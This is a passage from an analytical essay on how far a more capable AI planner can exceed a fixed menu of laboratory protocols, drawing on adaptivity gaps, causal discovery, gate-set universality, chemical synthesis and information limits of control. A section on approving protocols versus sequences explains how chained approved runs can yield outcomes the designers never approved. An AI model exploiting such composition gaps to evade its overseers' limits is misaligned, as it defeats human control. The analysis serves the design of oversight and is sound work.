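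The best fixed plan tests ten candidates in each group. It has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding one that works in a given group, so it covers 6.5 groups on average. An adaptive planner moves to the next group as soon as it finds a candidate that works, and covers about 8.8. That is 1.35 times as many, and the ratio approaches 1.58 as the numbers grow.

Bradac, Singla and Zuzic (2019), in *(Near) Optimal Adaptivity Gaps for Stochastic Multi-Value Probing*, showed that this ratio is at most 2 when returns diminish and the results of different tests are independent, and that some problems reach 2. The result holds for any limits on the order of tests, as long as a planner may stop partway through a permitted sequence.

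The tree is consistent with this limit because it is meant to finish the task in as few tests as possible. Golovin and Krause show that this can save a huge number of tests even when returns diminish. Independence also fails in much of science. In the search for a threshold dose, for example, one result settles what half the other tests would show.

The gap in value can also grow when the rules about which tests and results can go together are more complicated. Rubinstein and Singla (2026), in *Secretary, Prophet, and Stochastic Probing via Big-Decisions-First*, construct problems where the gap grows roughly with the square of the logarithm of the number of options. In these problems, the adaptive planner gains by testing the most valuable options first, then fitting the smaller decisions around what it finds. Bradac and colleagues note that the gap has no limit when there is no restriction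 on how results combine.

### Runs that are valuable only together

Suppose a product is in one of 1,024 wells. The menu has one protocol that empties any chosen well and ten that each reveal one binary digit of the number of the well that holds the product. The budget is 11 runs.

A clue yields no product, so a planner that greedily maximizes product never requests one. It empties 11 of the 1,024 wells and succeeds about 1% of the time. A planner that reads all ten clues and then empties the right well always succeeds. With the same menu and budget, it succeeds about 93 times as often as the greedy planner.

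A planner could avoid this mistake by scoring runs for information instead of product, since each clue is worth 1 bit. Golovin and Krause therefore consider harder "treasure hunting" problems, in which groups of results encode the location in a complex way. They prove that for these problems, as for planning with hidden states generally, no fast algorithm can come anywhere near the best plan in every case, even with a much larger budget, unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false.

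Sengupta (2026), in *Depth or Description?*, studies a milder case. A planner has to predict a yes-or-no answer that depends on one of two pairs of features, and a separate context feature shows which pair is relevant. The answer is yes if exactly one feature in that pair is a yes, and no otherwise. The planner may ask three questions, each of which lowers its score by 0.03. It scores 1 for a correct prediction, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer.

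No single question reveals anything about the answer, so a planner that scores each question by how much it reveals rates them all worthless. The best plan is to ask for the context and then for both features in the relevant pair, which earns 1 − 3 × 0.03 = 0.91. The best fixed set of questions earns 0.44.

Sengupta's main finding is that a planner can often avoid deep lookahead by describing the problem better. If the planner scores each question by what the answer reveals about the hidden cause, and counts the context as part of that cause, the context question scores well immediately. On 16 noisy versions of a related task, this kind of score with a little lookahead came within about 0.003 of an exact three-step search and used about a twelfth of the computation. The advantage disappears when the description is poor. If the planner treats every feature as part of the cause, all the questions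 score about the same.

The ability to find a good description of a problem could well improve with general intelligence, and the 1.58 limit does not prevent this. Sengupta points out that diminishing returns are a property of the objective a planner uses, not of the task. A noiseless version of the problem does have an objective with diminishing returns, but its greedy guarantee requires about 28 tests when the budget is three.

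### How many experiments it takes to find causes

The effect of a menu is especially clear in causal discovery, where the aim is to find which variables directly affect which others. An experiment, or intervention, sets one or more variables to random values and observes the rest. A menu can limit how many variables the planner sets at once.

*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) calculates how many experiments are needed for N variables, assuming no hidden common causes and no feedback loops. If each experiment sets one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough, and even an adaptive strategy needs that many in the worst case. If an experiment can set any number of variables independently, about log₂ N + 1 are enough. For 1,024 variables, the wider menu reduces the worst case from 1,023 experiments to 11. The saving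 arises as in the pooling example, because an experiment that sets half the variables tests many pairs at once.

With a limit of 32 variables per experiment, their formula gives 111 experiments, which they took to be the minimum. *Learning Causal Graphs with Small Interventions* (Shanmugam, Kocaoglu and colleagues, 2015) later presented a scheme that needs at most 64, plus a round of passive observation to find which variables are linked. The earlier figure was therefore partly a result of which schemes people had thought of.

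Shanmugam and colleagues also proved that if all N variables are linked to one another and each experiment sets at most *k* of them, any planner needs at least N/(2k) experiments to identify the causes. With 1,024 variables, that is 16 experiments if the planner may set up to 32 variables at a time, and 512 if it may set only one. In these fully linked systems, a planner that follows a fixed rule for responding to results does no better in the worst case than a fixed plan. A planner that makes some of its choices at random can do better, because no arrangement of causes is then sure to be a bad case for it.

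Sparser systems reward adaptation far more. Choo and Shiragur (2023), in *Adaptivity Complexity for Causal Graph Discovery*, study planners that may run any number of interventions in each round but see the results only between rounds. With *r* rounds and *n* variables, the number of interventions in the worst case grows as r × n^(1/r), until *r* reaches log₂ n. For 1,024 variables in a chain, ignoring constant factors, this gives:

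| Rounds | Interventions |
|---|---|
| 1 (a fixed plan) | 1,024 |
| 2 | 64 |
| 3 | 30 |
| 5 | 20 |
| 10 | 20 |

A planner gets most of the saving from a single chance to respond to results, so making it commit to large batches restricts it much less than making it commit to the whole campaign.

Knowledge from earlier data can also reduce the number of experiments needed. *Almost Optimal Intervention Sets for Causal Discovery* (Eberhardt, 2012) gives an example with five variables, which could have 29,281 different causal structures. Passive observation narrows these to 12, and two well-chosen experiments are then enough to identify the right one in the worst case. Someone who starts without the observational data may need three.

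### Decisions partway through an experiment

Many laboratory procedures have several stages, and a planner can benefit from checking a sample partway through. Chen and colleagues suggest that planning only the next step may be adequate when each experiment is a single self-contained query, but that planning several steps ahead matters when effects are delayed or the sample's history is partly hidden.

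*Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs* (Torresi and Friederich, 2025) presents a planner for such procedures. Standard Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to past results, then picks the next settings based on their predicted performance and the uncertainty of that prediction. It normally treats the whole procedure as one step. This planner models each stage separately, takes intermediate measurements and keeps an inventory of half-finished samples, so it can either continue with a promising sample or start a new one. Across a wide range of simulated problems, it found good solutions sooner than the standard method, and its best solutions were better.

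Suppose that, for each sample, the first stage uses 1 unit of a 100-unit budget and the second uses 9, and that one sample in five is worth finishing. A planner that must finish every sample can complete ten, and about two of them will be good. If a free and perfectly accurate check is available after the first stage, the planner uses an average of 5 units to find each good sample and 9 to finish it, so it gets about seven. No planner can do this with a menu that offers only whole procedures. A menu that lets the planner measure a sample and pause improves the best possible result, and also gives planners more decisions to get right or wrong.

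### Small gains on simple problems

Choosing experiments cleverly may make little difference when there are few things to learn. In *When Should an AI Scientist Stop?*, Shah and Kartik (2026) tested CARTOGRAPH, a system that chooses experiments from a fixed list to decide between competing scientific models. Its main version picks the experiment that should most reduce uncertainty about the mechanisms on which the models disagree. A simpler rule picks the experiment whose predicted results differ most between models.

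In simulations with two mechanisms, CARTOGRAPH and the simpler rule tied in all 144 trials. With eight mechanisms, CARTOGRAPH picked the best next experiment 65% of the time, while the simpler rule did so 2% of the time. On a menu of seven experiments about how the body processes a drug, an earlier version of CARTOGRAPH beat the simpler rule in one case and tied in six, and the main version did no better.

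Shah and Kartik's theory explains this pattern. When half of what there is to learn is still unknown, even a crude rule spends about half its effort on the right questions. As the number of mechanisms grows and the unknown part becomes a small fraction of the whole, the crude rule wastes nearly all of its effort. The gain at eight mechanisms did not require exceptional intelligence, since a standard calculation of expected information gain picked the best experiment 63% of the time.

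Sengupta's results on real data are similar. On nine datasets, with up to ten yes-or-no features and three questions allowed, a planner that evaluated whole sets of questions did not differ detectably from either exact three-step search or the score that needs less computation. A better planner may have very little to improve when the menu is a short list of simple tests.

CARTOGRAPH also checks whether all of its models are wrong, which a planner that only maximizes information gain can miss. In three simulated cases where the true drug mechanism was not among the models, it first identified one model as correct, then retracted it as the data stopped fitting. Shah and Kartik also applied the check to 40 of the A-Lab's original claims of success. It flagged all four claims that a later manual analysis judged inconclusive, along with four of the 36 that the analysis confirmed.

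### Which menus favour each view

The ceiling view is most convincing for menus of tests where one result gives little information about the others, such as a list of separate samples to screen. It is also convincing when experiments have diminishing returns or when there are only a few possibilities to distinguish. An ordinary greedy planner already performs close to the ceiling on these menus.

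The weakening view is most convincing where one run makes another useful, as calibrations, clues and intermediate measurements do, and where many unknowns interact. A planner that scores each run separately may then achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible, and its failures would falsely reassure the menu's designers. Menus with branching questions are an intermediate case. Planners that can respond to results do much better on them, but today's simple algorithms can already respond this way, so more capable planners may gain little more.

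Adding a single protocol can change which view fits a menu. If pooling is added to a list of single-sample tests, any competent planner needs 10 tests instead of about 512, so the best possible result improves but a more capable planner has almost no room to do better. Adding the ten clue protocols to the 1,024 wells also improves the best possible result, but only for planners that understand how to combine the clues. Authors who judged each clue protocol by its own product would have no objection to any of them, because none makes a product.

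## Chaining protocols so that one run feeds the next

In the examples so far, one run has helped another mainly by providing information, but a run can also provide material. If the planner may use the dye from one run as an ingredient in the next, a short menu can lead to many more products than it has items, and a planner that finds good sequences may achieve far more than one that doesn't.

### What a menu can reach

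Using the product of one run as the input to another is called composition. Let R₀ be the materials in stock and Rₙ everything the planner can make with a chain of at most *n* steps. Then:

Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ, plus everything that some protocol makes from materials in Rₙ

A set of materials is closed under the menu if no protocol can turn its members into anything outside the set. The stock's closure is the smallest closed set that contains the stock, which is everything the planner could reach with unlimited runs. A budget restricts the planner to part of the closure, called the reachable set.

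The closure, meaning the set of outcomes that chained protocols can reach, can be tiny no matter how long the sequences are. If the menu has only "turn the lamp on" and "turn the lamp off", every sequence ends with the lamp either on or off.

Two operations commute if swapping them doesn't change the result. Adding red dye and then blue dye to water gives the same purple as adding blue first. Waxing part of a cloth and then dyeing it leaves a pattern, but dyeing it first does not, so those operations don't commute. If all 500 runs in the running example commuted, the outcome would depend only on how many times the planner used each one. The roughly 10²⁷⁰ possible sequences would then have at most about 10¹¹⁶ different outcomes, and ordering the runs well would give the planner no physical advantage.

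### Doubling and adding one

Suppose a menu has two operations, "double" and "add one", and the planner has to get from 1 to 1,000. A planner that only adds needs 999 steps. One that doubles until another doubling would overshoot reaches 512 in nine steps and then adds one 488 times, for a total of 497. The best plan takes 14 steps:

1 → 2 → 3 → 6 → 7 → 14 → 15 → 30 → 31 → 62 → 124 → 125 → 250 → 500 → 1,000

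To find it, the planner works backwards from 1,000, halving each even number and subtracting one from each odd number. An entry in the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), *Number of multiplications to compute n-th power by the Chandah-sutra method*, has a formula for the length of such a plan:

steps = (log₂ n, rounded down) + (number of 1s in n written in binary) − 1

In binary, 1,000 is 1111101000, so the plan takes 9 + 6 − 1 = 14 steps. OEIS's *Minimal number of steps to get from 0 to n* confirms that no plan is shorter. Reaching a million takes 25 steps, compared with 999,999 for the planner that only adds.

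The saving is enormous, but achieving it doesn't take much intelligence, because the rule for finding the best plan can be stated in one sentence. Chemistry has no equally simple rule for working backwards from a product, so a more capable planner could have a larger advantage there.

Now suppose the number counts units of material and the laboratory has 200 units. Doubling uses as much fresh material as the planner already has. Both planners must stop at 200, which the better planner reaches after 9 runs and the planner that only adds reaches after 199. With a budget of 100 runs, the better planner ends with 200 units, about twice the other's 101. Without the limit on material, it could reach 2¹⁰⁰ units, about 10²⁸ times as many as the other.

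A limit on material is much less restrictive if the number measures complexity. Suppose it is the number of links in a chain-like molecule, and "double" joins two identical chains end to end. A 1,000-link molecule needs only 1,000 links of material, and a drop of liquid contains more than 10²⁰ molecules. The stock therefore limits how much of the long molecule the planner can make, but hardly affects whether it can make any.

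### Universal gate sets

Quantum computing has the most exact results on what a short list of operations can achieve. A quantum computer stores data in qubits and changes it with operations called gates. A gate on a single qubit amounts to a rotation in three dimensions. A list of gates is universal if sequences of gates from it can approximate every possible operation to any desired accuracy.

The Solovay-Kitaev theorem says that these sequences can be surprisingly short. For a permitted error ε, the length grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of 1/ε:

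length ≤ constant × (log 1/ε)ᶜ

Dawson and Nielsen, in *The Solovay-Kitaev algorithm*, explain how coarse rotations can produce fine ones. Applying a rotation V, then a rotation W, then undoing V and then W has no net effect if V and W commute. If they are rotations of 0.01 radians about perpendicular axes, the result is a rotation of about 0.0001 radians. The algorithm uses such small rotations to correct its remaining error, repeating the process at finer scales. Each round makes the sequence five times as long and reduces an error of ε to roughly ε^1.5, so the length needed to reach a target error δ grows roughly as log^c(1/δ), with c ≈ 3.97.

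The theorem fails if all the operations commute. *Breaking the cubic barrier in the Solovay-Kitaev algorithm* (Kuperberg, 2023) notes that the required length then grows as a power of 1/ε itself. For example, if the only gate rotates a qubit about a fixed axis, ten times the accuracy takes about ten times as many steps.

Later methods have found shorter sequences of the same gates. Kuperberg reduced *c* to about 1.44, and *Breaking the cubic barrier for the inverse-free Solovay-Kitaev algorithm* (Bouland, Shyaka and Zhang, 2026) reports that a later method by Yehuda reaches 1.138 for a single qubit. No method can get *c* below 1 for every target, because there are too few short sequences to approximate every operation.

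| Method | c | Growth in length when the number of accurate digits doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Dawson and Nielsen | 3.97 | 15.7 times |
| Kuperberg | 1.44 | 2.7 times |
| Yehuda, for one qubit | 1.138 | 2.2 times |
| Lower limit for any method | 1 | 2 times |

These methods all assume that the list includes a way to undo each gate. Laboratory work is often irreversible, so a list without inverses is a closer comparison. For one qubit, Bouland, Shyaka and Zhang reduced *c* in this case from more than 8.62 to 2.988. Doubling the number of accurate digits now makes the sequence about 8 times as long, compared with nearly 400 times under the earlier method. They developed the new method with two AI models, GPT 5.6 Sol and GPT 6 Astra, over many rounds of interaction. This is good evidence for the weakening view, because better planning slowed the growth in sequence length while the gates stayed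 the same.

The comparison with a laboratory is still imperfect, because some physical processes, such as firing clay, can't be undone by repeating them. Repeating a rotation enough times nearly undoes it, just as turning a wheel almost all the way round has nearly the same effect as turning it back slightly.

Universality is also a poor guide to what a planner can do within a budget. *Information and Computation*, a review of classical and quantum computing, shows that the number of gates needed for a general operation on *n* qubits grows roughly as 4ⁿ, which is about a trillion for 20 qubits. With only 100 gates, no planner can perform most of the operations in the closure.

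### Universal chemical synthesis

Cronin, Pagel and Sharma (2026) make a similar argument about chemistry in *Chemputer and chemputation*. They claim that a programmable machine, the chemputer, can in principle make any stable molecule that chemists can isolate. Its four basic operations are adding matter, removing matter, adding energy and removing energy. To distil a liquid, for example, the machine heats it, draws off the vapour, cools the vapour and collects what condenses.

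The proof is by induction. Suppose the machine can make every molecule that takes *k* steps. A molecule that takes *k* + 1 steps has a precursor that takes *k*, so the machine makes the precursor and then carries out one more reaction. The argument depends on composition, because the machine has to keep the precursor and use it again.

This result doesn't carry over well to a menu of whole protocols. "Add matter" puts no restriction on what the machine adds, and the induction assumes that the machine can perform whatever reaction the last step requires. In an earlier version of the paper, Cronin, Pagel and Sharma (2024) describe the set of reagents as "finite, but extensible", and a planner with a fixed menu cannot extend that set. The proof is better read as a warning that a menu of very small commands may look restrictive while ruling out almost nothing.

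The practical evidence covers much shorter chains than the theory. Cronin and colleagues analysed 117 syntheses their machines had already carried out and showed that a common set of instructions could describe them all. The examples they break down have one to three reaction steps, and the number of instructions grows roughly in proportion to the number of reactions. As they acknowledge, many reactions remain poorly understood or unpredictable, and a person or a program must still find a recipe before a machine can carry it out.

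Their measure of complexity, the assembly index, is the smallest number of joining operations needed to build a molecule's structure if any part already made can be reused. For a molecule with B bonds, it lies between log₂ B and B − 1, a range similar to that in the doubling example. With 1,000 bonds, the index ranges from about 10 for a very repetitive structure to 999 for one with nothing to reuse. It doesn't count laboratory steps, which also depend on the available ingredients and reactions.

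### Billions of compounds from a few reactions

Chemical suppliers already sell compounds that nobody has made yet. BioSolveIT's *REAL Space* describes Enamine's catalog of 113.7 billion products, based on 161 reactions and 211,806 building blocks. Enamine makes a compound when a customer orders it, usually within three to four weeks, and succeeds more than 80% of the time.

The number is so large because the options for each ingredient multiply. A reaction that joins any of 1,000 acids to any of 1,000 amines can make a million products. A reaction that joins three ingredients, each from its own list of 1,000, can make a billion.

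The number of reactions matters much less. BioSolveIT's *Enamine's REAL Space September 2025 Update* (2025) lists 83 billion products made from 172 reactions and 192,487 building blocks. The catalog has since grown by 37%, with 11 fewer reactions and about 10% more building blocks. *SyntheMol-RL*, an AI system that designs antibiotics, used only 13 of the 169 reactions in an older version of the catalog, but those 13 could still make 30 billion of that version's 31 billion molecules. Removing 92% of the reactions therefore removed only about 3% of the products, so the length of a menu is a poor guide to how much it restricts a planner.

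These catalogs are weaker evidence about long chains. Enamine's *REAL Compounds* says that its standard products take one or two steps, with a success rate above 85%, and that a second class, which includes products of multistep syntheses, costs 50% more. The huge totals come mostly from the choice of ingredients. With a large enough stock, a menu could offer a vast number of one-step compounds even if no run used the product of another. The running example prevents this kind of growth because each choice of ingredients would count as a setting, and each protocol allows only 10 settings.

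A large catalog can also be narrow. *Docking 14 Million Virtual Isoquinuclidines against the μ and κ Opioid Receptors* found that one type of reaction, amide coupling, accounted for 71.4% of a set of 5.41 billion Enamine compounds. *An Open-Source Implementation of the Scaffold Identification and Naming System (SCINS)* sorted 48.2 million Enamine compounds into about 300 broad structural classes, and 1.9 million compounds from ChEMBL, a database of compounds tested for biological activity, into about 7,500. Under a finer classification, the Enamine set had more classes than ChEMBL, 17.4 million compared with 580,000. The few reactions produce many compounds that differ in detail but share a limited number of basic shapes.

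### Losses along the chain

Real chains lose material. If each step converts a fraction *y* of its input into the desired product, *n* steps leave *y*ⁿ of the starting material. At 80% per step, ten steps leave 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

| Yield per step | After 10 steps | After 20 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 1.2% | 0.00000002% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 37% |

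If all 2 millilitres of material in the running example went into the first of ten steps, and each step kept 80%, the equivalent of only about 0.2 millilitres would remain at the end.

Loss of material is a weaker limit on whether the planner can make something at all. Cronin and colleagues estimate that detecting a molecule reliably takes between a million and 100 million perfect copies. Starting from 6 × 10²³ copies, a chain with an 80% yield at each step could run for about 160 steps before the number fell below 100 million. Loss of material alone would not stop a planner from finding out whether a long route works, provided it could still pick out the product from the rest of the mixture.

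Purification makes that easier but loses more material. Without it, 89% of the material after the ten steps would be leftovers and by-products, some of which might interfere with later reactions. If the planner purifies after every step and loses 10% each time, the product is much cleaner, but the yield per step falls to 72% and only 3.7% remains at the end. Like the clue protocols for the 1,024 wells, a purification protocol makes no new product, but adding one may allow long chains on a menu that could otherwise support only short ones.

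Better planning can reduce the losses. Suppose a planner has to join eight pieces, with an 80% yield for each joining step. If it adds them one at a time, the first piece goes through seven steps and 21% of it reaches the product. If it joins them in pairs, then joins the pairs, then the two halves, each piece goes through only three steps and 51% reaches the product. Both plans take seven runs, but the second makes 2.4 times as much product from the same amount of each piece. Improving the yield of each step also helps, especially in long chains. Raising it from 80% to 95% gives 1.2 times as much product after one step and 31 times as much after 20. But no planner can raise a yield above 100%, so better yields can increase the product of a 20-step chain with an 80% yield per step by a factor of at most about 87.

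Errors can build up as losses do. Cronin and colleagues propose checking the material at each stage, then adjusting the conditions, repeating a step or going back to an earlier product if something is wrong. Their claim of universality depends on this correction. They have shown that machines with built-in sensors can correct some errors, but describe much of the full system as future work. If a menu offered few measurements, or none partway through a chain, even an excellent planner would be unable to tell where a long synthesis had failed.

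### Approving protocols and approving sequences

Suppose one protocol evaporates half the water from a solution of food colouring. The menu's designers test it, find that it doubles the colour's strength, and approve it. If the product of one run can be used in the next, ten runs can make the colour 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as strong, unless the colouring crystallises first. The original 2 millilitres will have shrunk to about 2 microlitres. A series of approved runs can therefore produce a concentration that the designers never approved.

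Testing each protocol on the materials in stock covers only R₁, the products of a single step. The planner may be able to reach R₁₀ or R₁₀₀. Authors could review the chains as well, but 50 protocols make 2,500 ordered pairs and 125,000 ordered triples, before counting different settings.

Software cannot solve this problem in general. In *Achieving Operational Universality through a Turing Complete Chemputer*, Gahler, Thomas and colleagues (2025) added "if" instructions to the language that controls a chemputer, then had it do simple computations with vials of coloured liquid, including adding 5 and 3. A language this flexible can express any algorithm, so no method can always prove that a program will never do a particular thing. Leaving "if" instructions off the menu does not remove the flexibility, because a planner that looks at each result before choosing the next run makes those decisions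 itself.

This impossibility result assumes that programs can be arbitrarily long. A campaign of 100 runs has a finite number of possible sequences, so someone could in principle check them all. In practice there are far too many, and checking each one means predicting what it would make.

Menu authors can sometimes use closure to avoid checking every sequence of protocols. Suppose a menu offers "double" and "add two", and the planner starts from 2. Both operations turn even numbers into even numbers, so no planner can reach 1,001. In a laboratory, authors could look for a set of harmless materials that includes the stock and is closed under every protocol. They would have to check each protocol on everything in the set, including intermediate products that nobody has made yet. If no protocol produces anything outside the set, every sequence is safe, however capable the planner is. Adding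 a single protocol can invalidate the proof, as "add one" would in the number example. The method also fails for properties that build up from run to run, such as the strength of the food colouring, unless something else limits them.

A simpler solution is to discard the product of each run. Every run then starts from the original strength, so the planner can never make the food colouring more than twice as strong. This removes composition completely if the laboratory discards everything. If 1% of a product stays in a shared vessel, the next run has an unlisted ingredient, and the order of the runs matters again.

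Discarding the products of each run prevents the planner from inventing a synthesis with several steps. The menu's authors can restore particular chains by approving each one as a single protocol, but only chains they have already thought of. The planner can still use what it learned from one run to choose the next.

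## What better prediction adds and where it stops

How much a planner can do with the results of each run depends on its world model, which it uses to predict what a run will do before carrying it out. A planner with a better world model wastes fewer runs, replaces some experiments with calculation, learns more from each result and may find uses for a protocol that its authors did not think of. Each of these gains eventually runs out, much sooner on some menus than on others.

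### Fewer runs and fuller readings

Suppose 5 of the 500 runs in the running example give a useful product. With a budget of 100 runs, a planner that picks at random without repeats finds one of the five on average. A better planner might have a simulation that correctly classifies 95% of useful runs and 95% of useless ones. On average, the simulation flags 4.75 useful runs (0.95 × 5) and 24.75 useless ones (0.05 × 495), so the planner can test everything it flags in about 30 runs.

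| Accuracy of the simulation | Runs needed to test everything flagged | Useful runs found |
|---|---|---|
| No simulation | 500 | 5 |
| 95% | 29.5 | 4.75 |
| 99% | 9.9 | 4.95 |
| 99.9% | 5.5 | 4.995 |
| Perfect | 5 | 5 |

The 95% accurate simulation replaces about 470 experiments. Raising its accuracy to 99% saves another 20, and perfecting it saves only 5 more. The menu contains five useful runs, so a planner with a budget of 100 finds only about 5% more of them with a perfect simulation than with the 95% one. If the goal is only to learn which runs work, a perfect simulation could replace the laboratory, but making the product still requires carrying out the five runs.

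AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the best-known case of calculation replacing experiments. It learned from shapes that laboratories had already determined, so earlier experiments made later ones unnecessary. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), an analysis of how AI might develop beyond human level, lists experiments that nobody can simulate precisely enough, such as those on living organisms, among the limits that would apply even to a superintelligence.

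A better planner can also learn more from the same reading. Suppose 500 explanations are equally likely, so that identifying the right one takes about 9 bits. A planner that records only whether each run succeeded gets at most 1 bit per run and needs at least nine runs. But if the instrument returns one of 1,024 distinguishable spectra, a run can yield up to 10 bits, and a single run might be enough. To identify the right explanation from one run, the planner must predict a different spectrum for each explanation. No planner can get more than 10 bits from one reading of that instrument.

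Unexpected uses are harder to quantify. Suppose a menu includes a protocol that measures how cloudy a liquid is, intended for checking whether a powder has dissolved. Growing bacteria also make a liquid cloudy, and a planner that predicts this can use the protocol to track their growth. The menu already allowed this use, so the true ceiling stays the same, but an estimate based only on the intended uses would be too low.

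### How much a few data can reveal

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) argues that people greatly underestimate how much a better reasoner could learn from very little data. In the story, the average person is far cleverer than the average person today, and stars begin to flicker at a rate of about one bit per second. After a month and a half, the flickers have added up to 4,194,304 bits, which form a single picture. Scientists spend ten years analysing it before the next one arrives. They work out that the pictures show objects in a five-dimensional space, then derive the physics of that space, and by the fifth picture they can predict almost exactly what they will see. Eventually they outwit the senders, who are slow and not very bright.

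Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame. It would be seriously considering the theory, though it might still prefer Newton's.

He accepts that data limit what anyone can deduce. On average, one bit can eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, and a bit uncorrelated with a quantity provides no information about it. But he objects to the assumption that any such limit must be low. A supernova's power is also limited, but it is still far too great for a flame-retardant suit to protect against.

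A laboratory campaign can produce a surprising amount of data by this standard. If each of 100 runs returned a spectrum of 1,000 points with 10 bits per point, the campaign would yield a million raw bits, about a quarter of the data in one picture in the story. But neighbouring points on a spectrum are usually similar, so the campaign would yield much less useful information than that.

*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a reply by a computational physicist, relies partly on this kind of redundancy. After 20 frames of a fall, the next frame adds hardly anything. A more serious problem is that the video may not distinguish between the competing theories. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 3 trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times as hard. The video shows only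 that both apples accelerate downwards, which fits Newton's law of gravity but also fits a constant downward force or a camera on an accelerating spaceship.

Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two masses in a laboratory, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. The article's pictures of an apple and some grass turn out to be computer graphics, made by software that contains neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's.

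Some readers defended Yudkowsky. One argued that general relativity may be about as simple as Newton's theory to someone who understands mathematics well enough, so a careful reasoner would consider both until the data favoured one. This is a fair reading of Yudkowsky's claim, but considering a theory is much less useful than knowing it is true.

The two sides disagree about how much ordinary observations reveal about the underlying laws, though both can accept the same mathematics. A menu makes that question more definite. If two theories predict the same reading for all 500 permitted runs, no campaign can change their relative odds, however intelligent the planner is. This does little harm while the planner stays within the menu, where either theory predicts the readings equally well. It could matter a great deal if people apply the planner's conclusions elsewhere.

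### Known laws and unknown consequences

The physicist concedes that a real planner would have far more information than a webcam provides. The planner could start with everything in the textbooks, including general relativity. But it could know the laws of physics without knowing what they imply for the contents of a particular flask.

The exact calculation is usually impossible. In quantum mechanics, describing N electrons on a grid with K points in each direction takes K³ᴺ numbers. A unit of table salt, with one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, has 28 electrons. Describing them with only ten grid points in each direction takes 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

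Physicists therefore use approximations, which are faster but less accurate. Suppose a fast method takes a minute for 100 electrons and its running time grows as the cube of the number of electrons. It will take about 17 hours for 1,000 electrons, but it may get an important property of a semiconductor wrong by a factor of two. If a more accurate method takes 100 minutes for 100 electrons and its running time grows as the fourth power, it will take nearly two years for 1,000 electrons.

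A more capable planner might well find better approximations. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without simulating how they fold atom by atom, which would usually take far too long. But some problems may have no good shortcut, and some facts can't be calculated from physical laws at all. A planner can't work out from chemical theory how much water got into a particular bottle of solvent last week, so it has to measure the water or find someone who knows.

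### How close planners are to the best possible

François Chollet, an AI researcher who specializes in measuring machine intelligence, argues that there is a limit to how much intelligence can improve. He describes intelligence as a conversion ratio, meaning how efficiently a system turns experience into knowledge that works in new situations. The ratio has a best possible value, so he compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly round, more polishing makes little difference. Chollet doesn't think the cleverest people have quite reached this limit. He counts speed and memory as separate advantages, which people can mostly get from tools.

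Suppose a planner extracts a fraction *q* of the useful information in its results. A perfect planner would learn 1/*q* times as much from the same results, which is only 1.25 times as much if *q* is 0.8 but 1,000 times as much if *q* is 0.001. Chollet's argument implies that *q* cannot exceed 1, but nobody knows what it is for today's planners. *From AGI to ASI* uses AIXI, a theoretical ideal that no real computer could run, as its upper limit on machine intelligence, and notes that a significant gap remains between this theory and current practice.

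In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell replies to Chollet that the best ratio depends on the kind of problem. Human working memory holds about seven items, which suits problems that people can divide into small parts. Protein folding depends on thousands of interactions at once. A notebook can store them all but doesn't help anyone think about them together, and AlphaFold succeeded where decades of human effort had not. If Towell is right, a planner might be close to ideal on a menu of simple tests and far from ideal on one whose ingredients interact in complicated ways.

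Comparing how efficiently people and AI systems learn is difficult. In the discussion of *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, one reader points out that people bring prior knowledge to supposedly abstract puzzles and can seek out information they lack. A planner with a menu can also seek out information it lacks, so how well it learns from a fixed set of data may be a poor guide to how quickly it would learn in a laboratory.

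Small improvements near the limit can still matter in a long campaign. A reader of *Why do people think intelligence will be easy* gives the example of recognizing everyday objects, where someone whose accuracy fell from 99.9% to 99% would make noticeable mistakes and find long tasks difficult. Suppose a plan has 100 steps and fails if the planner predicts any of them wrongly. It succeeds 37% of the time if each prediction is 99% accurate, 90% of the time at 99.9%, and 99% of the time at 99.99%. The first tenfold reduction in errors makes the plan about 2.5 times as likely to succeed, while the next makes it only 1.1 times as likely. A planner that can notice a failed step and repeat it gains less from extra accuracy.

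### What information adds to control

Prediction gives a planner influence only if it can act on what it predicts. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how much information can add. They measure control by the entropy that a controller removes from a system, because bringing a system reliably into a chosen state means reducing the uncertainty about which state it is in:

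ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X; C)

- ΔH(closed) is the number of bits of entropy removed by a controller that uses feedback, meaning that its action depends on the system's state.
- ΔH(open) is the most that any controller could remove without observing the state.
- I(X; C) is the mutual information between the system's state X and the controller's choice C, or how many bits the choice reflects about the state.

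*Proof Explained*, a guide to the theorem, gives the main idea of the proof. On the occasions when the feedback controller chooses one particular action, it does exactly what a controller without feedback would do if it always chose that action, so the action can remove at most ΔH(open). Any further reduction must come from the controller's information about the state when it chose.

Suppose a carousel has eight positions and a sample is equally likely to be in any of them, so there are 3 bits of uncertainty about its position. The menu's only protocol turns the carousel by a chosen number of places. Without a sensor, the planner can't reduce the uncertainty, because the sample is still equally likely to be anywhere after the turn. If a sensor shows which half of the carousel holds the sample, the planner can always bring the sample into the front half, which removes 1 bit. If the sensor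 shows the exact position, the planner can always bring the sample to position 1, which removes all 3 bits.

Adding a protocol that moves the sample to position 1 from any starting position raises ΔH(open) from 0 to 3 bits. A planner with no information about the starting position then does as well as one with complete information.

The theorem supports both views. When the carousel can only turn, everything the planner achieves comes from information, so a better-informed planner achieves more with the same protocol. But the menu determines ΔH(open), and its sensors limit how much the planner can observe. Better reasoning can only help the planner use more of the information already in a reading.

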